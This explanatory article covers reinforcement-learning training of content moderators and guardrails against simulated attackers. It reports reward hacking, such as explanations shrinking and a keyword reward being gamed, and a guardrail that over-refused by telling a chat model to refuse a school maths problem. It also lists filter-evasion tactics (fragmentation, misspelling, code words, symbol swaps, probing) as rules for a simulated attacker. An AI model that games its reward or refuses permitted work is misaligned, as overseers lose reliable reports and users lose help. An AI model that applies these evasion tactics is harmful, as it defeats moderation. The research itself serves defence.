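# Reinforcement learning against simulated adversaries for robust content moderation

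## What content moderation systems do and why they are trained against attackers

Content moderation means checking posts, messages, images and videos against a set of rules and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Social networks, shopping sites, games with chat and companies that offer chatbots all do it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the output of Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of items in a single quarter, too many to check them all by hand. Platforms therefore leave much of the work to software. Here, *moderator* always means the program that makes the decision, not a human reviewer. It may be a small classifier that only sorts text into categories, or a large language model that reads the rules and reasons about them.

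Some users rewrite content that breaks the rules until it gets past the moderator. One response, which several laboratories pursued in 2025 and 2026, is to train the moderator against a simulated *attacker*, a program that keeps producing disguised violations as training examples.

### From a post to a decision

Suppose a marketplace for second-hand goods has a policy that members may not offer prescription medicines for sale. A member posts, "Half a box of sleeping tablets left over, £15, collect from the station." The moderation system receives the policy and the post together and returns a label, "violation", with a probability, such as 0.93. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar format for three classification tasks at Meta. A single prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the content,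 and the language model writes out its reasoning before it gives the label.

The marketplace takes a post down when the moderator's estimated probability of a violation reaches the *decision threshold*, a number that somebody has to choose. Any choice leaves two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is an allowed post that the moderator flags, such as a member's question about whether old sleeping tablets are safe to keep. A *false negative* is a violation that it misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and *recall* is the share of all violations that the moderator flags.

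Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive in a day and 100 of them break the policy. The same moderator, with the same probabilities, might give these counts at two different thresholds:

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed (false negatives) | Allowed posts flagged (false positives) | Allowed posts left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 9,860 | 67% | 80% |
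| 0.4 | 92 | 8 | 230 | 9,670 | 29% | 92% |

Lowering the threshold catches twelve more sellers and takes down 190 more innocent posts. Because recall can rise this way without any change to the model, a recall figure means little on its own. Researchers often fix either precision or recall and report the other, as Liu, Lu and colleagues do with recall at 90 percent precision. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since a moderator that approved every post would be right 99 percent of the time.

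The same arithmetic applies to real platforms, where violations are rarer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta had also reported that less than 0.1 percent of all content produced in a quarter of 2025 was removed by mistake. That figure is much lower because it divides mistaken removals by all content rather than by removals alone.

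Precision is fairly easy to estimate. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers relabel a sample of the items the company acted on, sometimes in pairs, with a third person settling disagreements. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are mixed in with all the other content. Meta puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 1,300 random items to find one violation.

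*Over-blocking* means removing or refusing content that the policy allows, which is a false positive from the user's point of view. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that get past the moderator while remaining harmful. If a rewriting program turns the advertisement for tablets into an advertisement for a lamp, the moderator is right to approve it, and the attack has failed. Researchers use the term *label preservation* for the requirement that a rewritten example still deserve the label of the original.

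### Platforms, guardrails and chat models

The marketplace is an example of the platform setting, in which a moderator screens posts that people write for other people. A moderator can also screen the prompts that users send to a language model or the answers that the model produces, in which case it is called a *guardrail*. Its policy lists things the model must not help with, and a user's request takes the place of the post. The chat-model setting has no separate moderator. The language model itself has learned to refuse some requests, so refusal takes the place of removal, and refusing a harmless request is over-blocking.

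Most of the recent evidence on reinforcement learning against simulated attackers comes from guardrails and chat models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains chat models to withstand *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a forbidden answer out of a model. Its related work includes DuoGuard, which develops a safety classifier alongside a generator of attacks and so belongs to the guardrail setting. Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), *MAGIC* (2026) and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also concern language models. *GPT-Red* describes a large OpenAI effort whose main target is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while doing a job for someone else. Defending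 against prompt injection is not content moderation in the ordinary sense, though the training methods are much the same.

Platforms use reinforcement learning, but so far mostly without an opponent. The Meta work of Liu, Lu and colleagues trains on expert labels. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating short video advertisements, gets its harder cases by selecting labelled examples that the model repeatedly gets wrong and by joining related risky passages.

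One reason for caution in applying results from chat models to platforms is that disguised content has to meet different requirements. A jailbreak has to work only on the model that reads it, and Wallace and colleagues cite a line of research on automated searches for strings to append to a prompt. An advertisement for tablets must also make sense to a buyer.

The other reason is that violations are rare. A moderator that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one percent of allowed content has a precision of 99 percent on a test set that is half attacks and half harmless requests. On a platform where one post in a thousand breaks the rules, the same moderator would flag 999 allowed posts for every 90 violations it caught, a precision of about 8 percent. A training method that improves robustness but slightly increases over-blocking can therefore look worthwhile in one setting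 and be unusable in the other.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

Engineers usually build a moderation model with supervised learning. They show the model a post and its correct label, then adjust the model's internal numbers to make that label more probable. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a correct answer. The model tries an action, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

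Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the standard terms. An *agent* observes its surroundings, chooses an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations, though in content moderation the word also means a platform's content rules. An *episode* is one run of the interaction from start to finish. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode, E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T].

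For the marketplace moderator, the observation is the post and the rules, and the action is a written answer ending in a label. The reward might be 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, and the episode ends after that one answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

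When there are only two labels and the correct one is known, such a reward carries no more information than the label itself. But it can train the reasoning that precedes the label without anyone having to write example reasoning for the system to copy. The gain is larger for an attacker, because nobody has a list of correct disguises for a given post that it could imitate, but it is easy to check whether an attempt got through.

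Murphy also describes the *contextual bandit*, a special case in which actions earn rewards but don't influence what arrives next, such as a system that picks which advertisement to show on a web page. Training a moderator on stored posts fits this case, but once the moderator is in use, its decisions can affect what arrives next because users may rewrite blocked posts.

### Why a fixed set of examples falls behind

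Collecting labels is slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that Meta's policy staff first label a few hundred examples, and expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Many of those labels go back for correction, and each round of corrections adds several weeks.

In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) observed players of the online game rewording filtered messages and trying again in the same conversation. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that fine-tuning small models on real platform data barely helped against this kind of persistent rewriting.

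Retraining on stored data has a problem besides speed. The data set records disguises that worked, or nearly worked, against an earlier moderator. Once a retrained moderator catches those disguises, people trying to evade it have a reason to stop using them. Retraining therefore makes new posts differ from the stored ones, and a larger data set only delays this.

Researchers working on language models make the same complaint. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that models trained on a fixed set of hostile prompts remain vulnerable to attackers who change strategy. Wallace and colleagues blame the limited size of such sets, which lets a model overfit, meaning that it learns to handle the attacks it has seen and little else. Liu, Jiang and colleagues add that when the two sides take turns, attackers overfit to weaknesses that defenders have already patched, while defenders lag behind new attacks.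 All three papers introduce an alternative to fixed data, so the researchers have some incentive to portray such data unfavorably. Old examples remain useful for violations that nobody tries to disguise, and a platform can keep collecting new ones.

### Practice against a simulated opponent

*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Wallace and colleagues trace the early work to small image classifiers. In content moderation, an attacker supplies these inputs. A *rule-based attacker* alters text by following fixed, hand-written instructions. A *learned attacker* is itself a model, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that receives a reward for each violation it gets past the moderator. With either kind of attacker, a *judge*, which is a program or another model, decides the outcome of each round, and its verdict becomes the reward.

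If the moderator improves while a learned attacker stays fixed, the moderator soon has nothing left to learn from it. *Co-training* avoids this by updating both in the same training run, each against the current version of the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate the updates, freezing one side for a number of steps while the other learns, and then swapping. *Self-play* in the narrow sense is co-training in which a single model plays both roles, as in the system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a method in which the attacker trains against a collection of separate defender models.

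Any system trained on reward may find a way to earn it that its designers did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. This behaviour is also called reward hacking, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal definition in which a reward is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designer cares about.

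Both the defender and the attacker can earn reward without learning the intended behavior. A chat model rewarded only for withstanding attacks can score perfectly by refusing every request, so Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them. An attacker can earn reward for text that gets through because it no longer breaks any rule.

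More subtly, the moderator can exploit the simulation itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. In moderation, *simulator exploitation* happens when the moderator learns to spot a habit that the artificial attacker has and real users lack. It can then earn high reward in training while learning nothing about medicines or sellers.

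Training against a simulated attacker is more likely to help a moderation model handle real attackers when the simulated attacker disguises content in ways that people also use, and when the model cannot earn the same reward without interpreting what the content means.

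## Choosing the moderator's actions and reward

Before training a moderator with reinforcement learning, its designers must decide what it sees, which actions it can take and the reward for each outcome. A careless choice in any of these can train it to do something other than moderate content well.

### What the moderator sees and does

In the template Liu, Lu and colleagues describe for Meta's moderators, the content comes with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The policies follow in order, and the model must work through each one before giving a final assessment. The account details help when a post is ambiguous on its own. "Half a box left, collect from the station" could refer to chocolates, but it probably refers to tablets if the same member offered some last week.

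Most published systems give the moderator only two labels, violation or no violation. A platform also needs to escalate doubtful posts to a human reviewer and to suspend accounts. A guardrail can warn the chat model instead of refusing the request. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a risk label and a short explanation to the user's prompt before the model answers.

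Suspension needs particular care because it removes all of an account's later posts as well as the current one, while blocking removes only the current post. Suppose an innocent member would have written thirty more allowed posts. If the reward gives +1 for each correct approval, suspending that member forfeits thirty points. If the reward only subtracts points for errors, the moderator is penalized once for the suspension and loses nothing afterwards. With this second reward, a moderator could score very well in a simulation with long episodes by suspending everyone at their first post.

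### What a mistake costs

Suppose the marketplace gives the moderator a reward of +1 for a correct decision, −2 for a missed violation and −1 for blocking an allowed post. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the policy. Blocking it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and allowing it earns (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p. The two are equal at p = 2/5, so the moderator should block any post that is more than 40 percent likely to be a violation.

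If the marketplace drops the +1 and only penalizes errors, blocking earns −(1 − p) and allowing earns −2p, which are equal at p = 1/3. The penalty for a miss is twice the penalty for over-blocking in both schemes, but the thresholds differ because they depend on the reward gap between the right action and the wrong one. The break-even probability is the gap on acceptable posts divided by the sum of the gaps on acceptable and harmful posts. With the +1, the gap is three points on a harmful post and two on an acceptable one. Without it, the gaps are two and one.

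Escalation adds a middle band between allowing and blocking. If the reviewer decides correctly and the penalty for her time is 0.6, sending her a post earns a reward of +0.4. Allowing is then best when p is below 0.2, blocking is best when p is above 0.7, and posts in between go to the reviewer. If the penalty is only 0.1, the band runs from about 0.03 to 0.95, and she receives most of the doubtful posts on the platform.

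Many moderation rewards penalize both kinds of error equally. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) gives its multilingual guardrail +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one of either kind. *SA-DRL* (2026), a paper on detecting ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files), describes a reward of +1 for a correct classification, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. Under this reward, flagging is the better choice when the probability of ransomware is above 1/3. Switching to it from an earlier reward cut the rate of misses by 43 percent and raised the false-alarm rate by 0.20 percentage points. That increase may be acceptable in ransomware detection, where an analyst can reverse the quarantine that follows a false alarm. In content moderation with one violation per thousand posts, the same increase would add about 200 wrongful removals for every 100 violations.

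### How GRPO turns points into learning

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra component to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO doesn't need this component because it compares several answers to the same prompt.

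1. The model writes N answers to one prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
2. The reward function scores each answer, giving R₁ to R_N.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, A = (R − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. Larger advantages cause larger changes.
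5. It limits the change. If ρ is an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the algorithm maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε = 0.2, an answer that has already become 20 percent more probable earns no further credit.

Here are two groups of four answers under the marketplace's reward. One group responds to an advertisement for sleeping tablets and the other to a member's question about whether old tablets are safe to keep.

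| Answer | Advertisement (harmful) | Reward | Advantage | Question (allowed) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | +1 | +0.58 | Allow | +1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Block | +1 | +0.58 | Allow | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Block | +1 | +0.58 | Allow | +1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Allow | −2 | −1.73 | Block | −1 | −1.73 |

The advertisement's group has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.30, and the question's group has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The advantages are the same in both groups because dividing by each group's standard deviation cancels the difference between a two-point and a one-point penalty.

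This happens whenever a group contains only two different scores, and it undoes the choice of penalties. Among posts that look alike to the model, each harmful one now pushes it towards blocking as strongly as each allowed one pushes it away from blocking. The break-even probability therefore moves from 2/5 to 1/2, and it would be 1/2 whatever penalty the designer chose. Liu, Lu and colleagues and *BLM-Guard* use this form of the advantage, though neither sets unequal penalties for the two errors. Huang and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. Either variant would restore the threshold of 2/5, because harmful and allowed posts are then scaled by the same amount.

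When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post. *BLM-Guard* skips such groups and continues sampling until the scores differ. Many teams subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu, Lu and colleagues set it to zero because their moderators did better with more freedom to explore. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a small penalty in *Xuanwu*, a moderation model from the Chinese social-media company Hello Group.

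### Meta's experiments

Liu, Lu and colleagues drew their three tasks from Meta's production data but do not name the tasks. They used open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The team first rewarded the model for the correct final label. Accuracy soon stopped rising, and the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little more than "true" or "false". Liu, Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking. It might not matter to a platform that needs only the label, but Meta wanted reasoning that applied the policy. The shrinking also made the rate of factual errors in the explanations misleading, since it fell during training because shorter explanations make fewer statements that could be wrong.

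Without supervised training before the reinforcement learning, the model drifted off topic and ignored instructions. Supervised training prevented this, but the model then wrote fluent, well-organised arguments for the correct label that had no basis in the policy.

The remedy was *reward shaping*, which means adding terms to the reward that guide the model towards the desired behaviour. Meta's shaped reward gives equal weight to a correct label, the required output format, an explanation within a target range of lengths, and a *rubric* score for the reasoning. A human annotator or a judge model sets the rubric score by checking specific steps, such as whether the model compared two profile pictures correctly. The table gives the results on the first task as F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1.

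| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length reward raised one model's score by seven points but didn't help the other. The rubric raised their scores by twelve and six points, respectively. The test was small, so the margins are wide. For Qwen3 8B, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.58 around the lowest score and from 0.51 to 0.71 around the highest. The rubric probably helps, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

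Other teams reward shorter reasoning instead. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guardrail for text, images, video and audio that is rewarded for short reasoning only when its answer is correct, so it can still think at length about cases it gets wrong. Meta's length term seems to have prevented empty explanations, but these results don't suggest that longer reasoning is better in general.

A second difficulty was that the label's probability was usually close to 0 or 1, because a reasoning model's explanation tends to determine the label before the model writes it. A platform that moves its threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 then sees almost no change, and can no longer trade missed violations against wrongful removals. Meta addressed this by sampling several explanations for the same post and averaging the resulting probabilities. If four explanations end in "violation" at 0.99 and a fifth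 ends at 0.02, the average is about 0.80, which reflects the doubt. On the second task this raised recall at 90 percent precision by 0.03 to 0.05, and using more than about four samples added little. The method takes several times as much computing per post.

On the third task, the team used a less resource-intensive method. The model made a first decision, answered factual sub-questions (for example, whether the content contained a link) and then decided again. Recall at 90 percent precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59. The size of the increase mostly reflects how poorly the original scores worked for setting a threshold.

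Models that Meta trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised models trained on tens of thousands, but the method needed large batches and many sampled answers per prompt. On the first task, recall at 90 percent precision was 0.18 with 128 items per update and 0.81 with 1,024. Sampling eight answers per prompt gave 0.17 and sampling 64 gave 0.65, though 128 did slightly worse than 64. A team with a smaller computing budget could have tried the same method on the same labels and concluded that it does not work.

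To cut the data further, the team had Qwen3 8B label each of 677 training examples six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and a disagreement if they were mixed. Training on the 61 disagreements alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the easy examples. This is plausible because, in GRPO, an example on which all answers agree gives no signal about the label. The result comes from one task and one model, and the three reported subsets add up to 703 examples, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

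Hard examples, such as disguises that fool the moderator every time, are more awkward to train on. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so it has no correct answer to strengthen if every sample is wrong. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that dropping hard examples improves training, but their figures show an F1 of 0.86 without them and 0.87 with them. *BLM-Guard* deliberately trains on such examples but does not test that choice separately. Its reward gives half a point for naming the right kind of risk but the wrong violation, so some wrong answers can still score higher than others. An attacker used for training probably has to produce posts that the moderator catches some of the time.

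### More terms, more to exploit

Results from other companies also favour shaped rewards. *BLM-Guard*, which moderates video advertisements, scored 0.783 on strict accuracy (both the risk scenario and the violation type must be right) after supervised training. Reinforcement learning with the rule-based reward raised it to 0.801, and adding a model's critique of the reasoning raised it to 0.914.

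Zhang, Zhao and colleagues worked on spam images in which users distort or hide the text. Their reward is the sum of three terms, which score the label, the output format and the transcription of the forbidden text. The transcription term is 1 minus the number of invented and missed characters divided by the length of the true or transcribed text, whichever is longer. If the true text has ten characters and the model returns eight, of which seven are right, the score is 1 − (1 + 3)/10 = 0.6. With GRPO, the share of forbidden characters that the model recovered rose from 76.42 to 82.82 percent, while the false-positive rate fell from 0.12 to 0.08 percent. This is encouraging evidence from a platform that faces disguised content, but a model that recovers more of the text does not necessarily catch more violations.

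Each added term also gives the model another way to exploit the reward. The transcription score compares collections of characters, so it appears to give full marks to the right characters in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues saw a clearer failure when they tried to make their guardrail's explanation match its label by rewarding it for sharing keywords with a reference answer. The model learned to write "harmful" above an explanation arguing that the request was harmless, and it still scored well. They replaced the keyword count with a judge model that gives 1 only if the label is right and the explanation agrees with it, and 0 otherwise.

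### When blocking everything pays

The most damaging shortcut is to block everything, which needs no clever wording. Under the marketplace's reward, a moderator that is right 90 percent of the time on both harmful and allowed posts earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 per harmful post and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 per allowed post. A moderator that blocks everything earns +1 on every harmful post and −1 on every allowed one. Which moderator earns more depends on the share of posts that are harmful.

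| Share of harmful posts | Right 90% of the time | Blocks everything | Allows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | −0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.98 | −1.97 |

When more than about 86 percent of posts are harmful, a moderator that blocks everything gets more reward than a careful one. Training against an attacker raises the share of harmful posts, because the attacker produces only attempted violations.

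Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, documented such a collapse in a guardrail. They trained a small model to write a one-sentence safety note in front of each user's prompt, which a larger chat model read along with the prompt. When they trained the small model only on adversarial prompts, it learned to write warnings whatever the input. Given a school mathematics problem about children following an ice cream truck, it warned of an attempt to get around the safety filters and told the chat model to refuse. The chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, solved the problem correctly without the note but refused to answer when the note was added. The paper gives only this example and does not report how often the failure happens.

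Like Bullwinkel and colleagues, they then mixed harmless requests into the training, using mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They included only problems that a 70-billion-parameter model had solved 16 times out of 16, so that a wrong answer would point to a bad safety note rather than a hard problem. Nearly every answer was then correct, which left GRPO with little difference in reward to learn from, so they gave 0.8 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 more for a short one. The finished guardrail passed every problem in a standard set of school mathematics questions and 99.47 percent of a sample of general exam questions.

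Those tests are easy, however, because neither test's questions look much like dangerous requests, and the harmless training examples came from the same collection of mathematics questions as one of the tests. A moderator could pass both by learning that mathematics questions are safe. A harder test uses *benign look-alikes*, which are allowed items that resemble violations, such as the question about old sleeping tablets. Khosravi and colleagues built them into a guardrail that checks prescriptions against a patient's records. About half of their safe cases contain something that looks risky but is clinically harmless.

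Look-alikes did not reliably prevent false alarms. Khosravi and colleagues trained twelve supervised models further with GRPO, rewarding the right verdict and the right risk categories. False alarms rose on seven models and fell on five. ShieldGemma-2B, a small guardrail model, went from flagging 15.4 percent of safe prescriptions to 40.1 percent, while its recall on unsafe ones rose only from 95.3 to 98.4 percent. With Qwen3 4B, the same reward nearly halved false alarms, from 24.6 to 12.9 percent, but recall also fell somewhat. The starting model evidently matters as much as the reward, so a team has to measure over-blocking again for each model it trains.

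Reinforcement learning also needs harmless examples that the guardrail did not see in supervised training. When Huang and colleagues drew harmless examples for both stages from the same sources, the guardrail earned nearly perfect reward in training but became worse at recognising harmless prompts in testing. They now require some of the harmless data sets used in reinforcement learning to be absent from supervised training.

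Another remedy is a larger penalty for refusing or removing something harmless, though adding harmless posts is more dependable. *MAGIC* includes a separate refusal term in its reward. For the marketplace moderator, with 95 percent harmful posts, the over-blocking penalty would have to exceed about 5.3 points before careful moderation scored higher than blocking everything. If all the posts are harmful, no penalty helps because there is nothing to over-block. Raising the penalty also has no effect when GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation and a group contains only two distinct scores.

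Training on the platform's real mix of posts would cause the opposite problem. If fewer than about 7 percent of posts are harmful, a moderator that allows everything earns more reward than one that is right 90 percent of the time. Designers therefore have reason to train on a more even mix and correct the threshold afterwards. Suppose the marketplace trains on half harmful and half allowed posts, but only 1 percent of its real posts are harmful. A post then has to score about 98.5 percent under the training mix before its real probability of being a violation reaches 2/5. Averaging four explanations gives scores too coarse for a threshold this high. With labels as polarised as Meta's, a post would in practice reach that score only if all four explanations ended in "violation", so it would stay up if even one ended differently.

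## Writing a rule-based attacker

Training on an even mix of harmful and allowed posts takes far more disguised violations than a marketplace is likely to have. A rule-based attacker can supply them by rewriting existing violations. To build one, designers collect examples of real evasion, turn them into rewriting rules and decide when the attacker should change tactic. They also simulate ordinary users and decide what the attacker and the moderator can each see.

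### Collecting real evasion

Kaushik and Hasan recorded 336 hours of video of the chat window in four popular Roblox games and used text recognition to extract about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces the text it blocks with hash signs, which appeared in about 4 percent of the messages. This let the researchers see when the filter had blocked a player's text and what that player typed next.

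To study evasion, they sampled players from the four games who had at least seven masked messages, and kept reading until new players revealed no new techniques. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 players and found six kinds of disguise. The right-hand columns of the table give a rule based on each one for a simulated marketplace seller.

| Disguise on Roblox | What players did | Rule for the simulated seller | What the moderator must see to catch it |
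|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Spread one message over several lines | Split the offer between a post and its replies | Neighbouring posts |
| Lexical retry | Restated blocked content in a new form or order | Reword the offer | The post itself |
| Altered spelling | Misspelled the blocked word | Misspell the medicine's name | The post itself |
| Code words | Used a short form or substitute that others understood | Take a substitute from a list | The context, and current slang |
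| Symbol substitution ("leet speak") | Swapped letters for similar-looking characters | Apply a table of swaps | The post itself |
| Probing | Tried variants to find out what would pass | Send variants until one gets through | Earlier blocked attempts |

Fragmentation was the most common tactic. It works against a filter that checks each message alone, and the hash signs show players which words to change. One player who could not name an outside chat app tried an abbreviation, complained about the filter, and then hinted at the name piece by piece until it was obvious.

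A designer can use this study to choose the attacker's tactics, but not to decide how often it should use each one. The 94 players are fewer than one in a thousand of those recorded, and the researchers chose them because the filter kept catching them. The recordings also show chat after moderation, so only successful evasions are readable, and failed ones appear as rows of hash signs. Many Roblox players are children, and their spelling mistakes can look like attempts to evade the filter.

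Code words vary by platform. All the ones that Kaushik and Hasan saw were insults, but *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, found 13 kinds of coded term covering several sorts of harmful content. These terms appeared in at least 11 percent of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds. They look like innocent words, so a rule that alters spelling will never produce them. The marketplace would have to collect its own examples, starting with posts that reviewers removed after the moderator had approved them.

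### Turning examples into rules

*Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early generator of camouflaged text, based on published accounts of how people hide words from filters. The program first uses a language model to pick out up to five words that carry most of a sentence's meaning, because people who camouflage a message usually alter only the important words. It then reorders syllables in 10 percent of cases. In the rest, it swaps letters for similar-looking characters 45 percent of the time, inserts punctuation 25 percent of the time and does both 30 percent of the time.

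These percentages are the team's best guess at real usage. Real users tend to stick to one replacement for a given letter, and the program does the same 60 percent of the time.

Because the program makes the changes itself, it can label every altered word without an annotator. The team produced about 335,000 labelled texts in five languages this way, and their best detector reached an F1 of 0.88 at finding the altered words and naming the method. But the same generator, with the same settings, produced both the training and the test texts, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle disguises that people invent later. The source texts were news commentary, TED talks, Wikipedia articles and web pages, so the detector learned to recognise altered words rather than violations, and many gamers alter words just for fun.

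For moderation, the rules have to start from posts that break the policy and disguise them while keeping them readable. Disguised wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation is called *algospeak*. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested five levels of disguise using 700 examples and seven language models. Stronger disguises escaped detection more often but were harder to understand, and both effects partly followed S-shaped curves.

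An attack on the marketplace succeeds only if the post gets past the moderator and a buyer still understands it. Suppose these two events are independent, and the probability of each depends on how heavily the post is disguised.

| Disguise | Gets past the moderator | Buyers who understand it | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Heavy | 90% | 10% | 9% |

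At full strength, the rules would produce heavy disguise, which real sellers have little reason to use. Worse, much of the output would no longer be recognisable as an offer of tablets, yet the program would still label it a violation. The rules therefore need a cap on their strength. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* can't provide the number, because it used language models in place of human readers and all its text was English misinformation about COVID-19. The marketplace could find its own cap by asking people to read samples at each strength.

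### When the attacker changes tactic

A program that rewrites a post only once would leave out the repeated attempts that filtered Roblox players made. Suppose the moderator catches 90 percent of disguised offers. If each seller makes up to four attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, about 34 percent of sellers (1 − 0.9⁴) get an offer through. Real attempts are not independent. Sellers learn from each block, which raises the figure, while a moderator that takes earlier blocks into account can lower it. The marketplace should therefore measure the share of sellers who get an offer through, as well as the share of posts.

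The simplest rule for changing tactics is to follow a fixed sequence. The simulated seller posts a plain offer, misspells it after the first block, switches to a code word after the second, splits the offer across posts after the third, and gives up after the fourth.

*Guardrail Arena*, a small public training environment for guardrails, gives a full example of such a specification. The guardrail reads each prompt and the conversation so far, then chooses to allow, refuse, modify or escalate. The penalty for a missed attack is twice that for over-blocking, and a running risk score for each user increases the penalty for later misses. In the hardest task, the attacker adapts to the guardrail's decisions deterministically, so the same decisions from the same starting point lead to the same attacks. The site had logged only 36 episodes, too few to judge whether training there improves a guardrail.

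A deterministic attacker makes runs easy to repeat and faults easy to trace. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) recommend one for early debugging. Their guidance comes from a workshop of 25 people who build simulated computer networks in which software learns to fend off intruders. They expect a defender trained only against fixed attackers to be brittle, and ask for attackers that act partly at random, switch strategy and adapt.

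The marketplace could get some of this with little extra work. Its simulated sellers might follow the ladder 70 percent of the time and otherwise pick a tactic at random. Some might quit at the first block, and others might wait a day before posting again. The sellers would still be a written program, and the designer could rerun it exactly by fixing the random seed.

### Simulating ordinary users

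Hicks and colleagues consider simulated legitimate users as important as simulated attackers. Without legitimate users, they write, a defender may learn to protect the network in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. This is the judgement of network security practitioners, not an experimental result, but the reasoning applies directly to over-blocking.

Adding allowed posts means the moderator no longer gains by blocking everything. It can still use any other difference between the simulated sellers and the simulated members, and a careless designer can create such differences without noticing. For example, on the day described earlier, the marketplace's moderator flags 80 harmful posts and 40 allowed ones. If 60 percent of the blocked sellers and 30 percent of the wrongly blocked members try again, there are 48 retries from sellers and 12 from innocent people. If the simulated members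 never retry, every retry in training is a violation, and the moderator earns full reward by blocking them all. On the real marketplace, it would then block those 12 people a second time.

Code words raise the same problem. If sellers start calling tablets "buttons" and the designer adds that word to the attacker's list, the simulation also needs ordinary members who sell actual buttons. Otherwise, the moderator will learn to remove their posts. Likewise, if the attacker misspells words, some ordinary members should misspell them too.

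Hicks and colleagues advise using real logs to build and check simulated users. The marketplace could draw its simulated members' posts from allowed posts, including ones it removed by mistake and later restored. It could then compare simulated and real members on features such as spelling errors, posting times and how often they repost. If a simple classifier can still tell the two groups apart, the moderator might be able to as well.

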